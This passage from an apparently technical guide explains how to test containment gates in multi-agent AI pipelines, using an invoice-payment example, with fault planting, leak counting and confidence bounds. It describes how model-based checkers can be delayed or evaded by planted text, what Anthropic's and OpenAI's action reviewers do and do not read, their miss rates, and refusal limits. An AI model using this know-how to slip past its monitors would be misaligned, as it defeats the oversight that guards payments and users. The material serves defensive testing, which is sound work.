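6. Repeat the same cases with no containment, with halting, and with every action held.
7. Have the reviewer approve the flagged output in some runs and reject it in others.

Testers need the independent list in step 1. If they use the pipeline's graph to decide which actions are dependents, any arrow missing from the graph will also be missing from the test, and a leak will look like a correct release. Benchmarks such as TaintBench come with known links, but a company has to write the list for its own pipeline.

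#### A fair comparison

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares each run containing an error with a reference run of the same case under the same settings. The reference run doesn't have to be correct, because the comparison concerns what changed. Yu and colleagues plant errors either at one agent or in an input that several agents share, which corresponds to the difference between E2 and R. They also measure how strongly each agent passes errors on, and combine these measurements along the workflow to predict which setups are most susceptible. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, against 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. A company with too many steps to test could use such estimates to decide which to test first.

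Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) show how a mismatched reference can mislead in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They planted a wrong figure in the first stage of a pipeline that solves mathematics problems, then let the later stages see the original problem again. With one model, the faulty pipeline scored 183% of what a fault-free pipeline scored when its later stages could not see the problem again, but 96% of what a fault-free pipeline scored when they could.

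Bu and colleagues also repeated some runs without changing anything, and up to 4 of 120 answers changed even with the model's random sampling turned off. A difference of three or four answers in a 120-case test therefore isn't enough to show that the scheme had an effect.

#### Which faults to plant

The planted faults should include some that look normal. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between agents in 100 tasks. They call a failure silent if the run continues after the fault without rejecting the message, and later fails. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when the message was readable but missing some content, and zero when the final handoff never arrived. A test that only drops messages would therefore make the checks look much better than they are. For the invoices, testers should misplace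 a decimal point, omit a line and supply last month's bank details.

Testing a scheme with one kind of fault cannot show how it handles others. With the same workflow layout, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping tasks but only 3.1% of software repairs to fail, while missing content caused 53.0% of shopping tasks and 100% of software repairs to fail. The effect also depends on where the fault occurs. On website administration tasks, two of the three layouts never succeeded after losing the final handoff, but they succeeded in 35 to 76% of cases after losing an earlier tool result, often because the agent could look the information up again.

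Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults in their main experiment but excluded 318 that never took effect, mostly because the run had ended too early. If testers kept such runs, each would count as a successful containment even though no fault had occurred.

The run with no containment is a similar check, showing whether E2's wrong amount would reach a payment without the gate. If it wouldn't, the absence of wrong payments is no evidence that the gate works. This matters because about 10% of the runs in which a fault had a recorded effect on the agents still completed their task.

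Testers can use existing tools for some of this work. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that plants faults in messages, tool calls and model calls, and labels each fault in the run's log. The pipeline's own checks must not have access to those labels.

#### Flags and logs

Testers should run the cases twice, once with flags they raise themselves and once with only the real checks. The second run is closer to what the company will experience because it also includes missed faults and slow verdicts.

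Counting leaks requires records from the systems that receive the actions, because an action that bypasses the gate may not appear in the pipeline's log. Zhan and colleagues used the devices' records in their smart-home tests. All 1,870 changes in a lamp's state matched a command that the gateway had released, and none of the 704 commands it had held reached a lamp. The invoice testers could use a test account at the bank and compare its statement with the gate's log. They should also check the supplier's test mailbox, in case the accounting program sends emails by itself.

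The test has to include rejecting an output, because the study of n8n workflows found that an approval step can have no effect.

### What zero leaks shows

A test with no leaks doesn't establish a leak rate of zero. If the true rate is *q* per run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

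*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The same calculation gave 299 verified amounts for an error rate of 1%. Airlock had no leaks after containment in 279 runs, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1.1%. A single leak raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

For the invoice pipeline, four possible origins and three flag times make 12 combinations. Running each one 25 times gives 300 runs, enough for an overall bound of 1%. The bound for any single combination is looser, at about 11%, so a fault that leaks occasionally in just one combination could easily go unnoticed.

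Repeated runs of one case also provide less evidence than runs of different cases. With groups of *m* runs and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the effective number of runs is *n* divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With groups of eight and Xin's correlation of 0.53, the divisor is 4.71. A test of 100 cases with eight runs each would then count as about 170 runs rather than 800, and the bound would rise from 0.4% to 1.8%. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by calculating their confidence intervals from whole tasks, because the 18,900 runs in their main experiment came from only 100 tasks.

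The bound also applies only to the kinds of fault that the testers planted. An attacker will look for the others.

### Attacks on availability

A scheme that holds actions on suspicion gives anyone who can trigger a flag some power to delay work. For example, an attacker who can't get a false payment past the gate may still be able to stop real payments by triggering flags.

#### Flags on shared inputs

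The damage grows with the number of actions that depend on the flagged output. Suppose the pipeline makes 100 invoice payments and produces one report. A flag on one invoice amount withholds that payment and the report, but a flag on the register of bank details withholds all 100 payments. If suppliers can edit their own entries and the check flags the register as a whole, one supplier can block every payment by entering an absurd account number.

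The company can reduce this power without ignoring flags:

- Check and mark each supplier's entry separately.
- Keep the last approved version of the register available, and let payments to suppliers whose entries haven't changed use it.
- Send the report without the marked invoices, since otherwise any supplier can hold up M with an invoice that doesn't match its order.

Switching off the check on important inputs would solve the availability problem, but it would remove protection where a wrong entry can misdirect the most money. Testers can find the inputs that need splitting by raising a false flag on each one in turn and comparing how much work is kept.

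#### Overloading the checker

An attacker can also try to keep the checker from reaching a verdict. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that material an agent reads can slow a model-based checker so much that it delays every agent sharing the checker.

A queue makes this worse because one slow check delays every output behind it. If a single checker normally takes two seconds per output and works in order of arrival, an output that takes five minutes to check uses up the time of 150 normal checks.

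| Defence | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit per check | a slow output can't occupy the checker for long | the output has no verdict, and many slow outputs can still form a queue |
| Separate checkers for groups of suppliers | a delay stays within one group | spare capacity costs money, and shared inputs still affect everyone |
| Limit on checks per supplier | one supplier can't fill the queue | an honest supplier with many invoices may have to wait |
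| Less outside text for the checker | planted text has fewer ways in | the checker may lack evidence it needs |
| Code in place of a model | the running time is predictable | the check covers only what a rule can express |

Anthropic's classifier combines two of these ideas. It doesn't read the results of the agent's tools, where planted text usually arrives. This also means it can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up. Its first stage answers only yes or no, without written reasoning, so most checks are short. The slower second stage reduces false alarms but raises the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

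The purchase-order check only compares two amounts, so no text on an invoice can slow the comparison. But the model call that extracts one of those amounts needs its own time limit.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends cutting the number of reviews by narrowly defining which routine actions may run without one. Broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that starts with "python", would also remove the protection that reviews provide.

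#### When a check doesn't finish

A pipeline that sets a time limit on checks needs a rule for outputs that have no verdict when the limit is reached. An attacker who slows the checker can get bad outputs through if the pipeline treats these outputs as passed, or stop all work if it treats them as rejected and halts.

With a separate "check timed out" marker, the attacker can still delay payments that depend on the output, but unrelated payments go out. The company should decide in advance how to respond for each type of action, because staff with a growing queue will be tempted to approve payments without checking them. It also needs a deadline after which a person takes over, or a timeout will block a payment permanently.

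OpenAI's coding agent already handles review timeouts and refusals differently. After a timeout, it is told that the timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe. After a refusal, it is told not to pursue the same result by another route.

Limits on repeated refusals need similar care. OpenAI's system interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's hands over to a person after three in a row or 20 in total, and ends the process if nobody is available. These limits stop an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of three given reviews in a row all being wrong would be about 1 in 16 million. But an agent that retries a wrongly refused action will probably meet the same error again, and an attacker who can trigger refusals could use the limit to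 end the session. The invoice pipeline should count refusals separately for each origin, so that three failed attempts at P2 don't stop P1.

Testers can cover these cases by deliberately slowing the checker, switching it off in the middle of a run and repeating the planted faults. They should also test how the gate handles the waiting outputs when the checker comes back. Those outputs still need their checks, and a gate that released them all unchecked could cause a leak even after a short outage.
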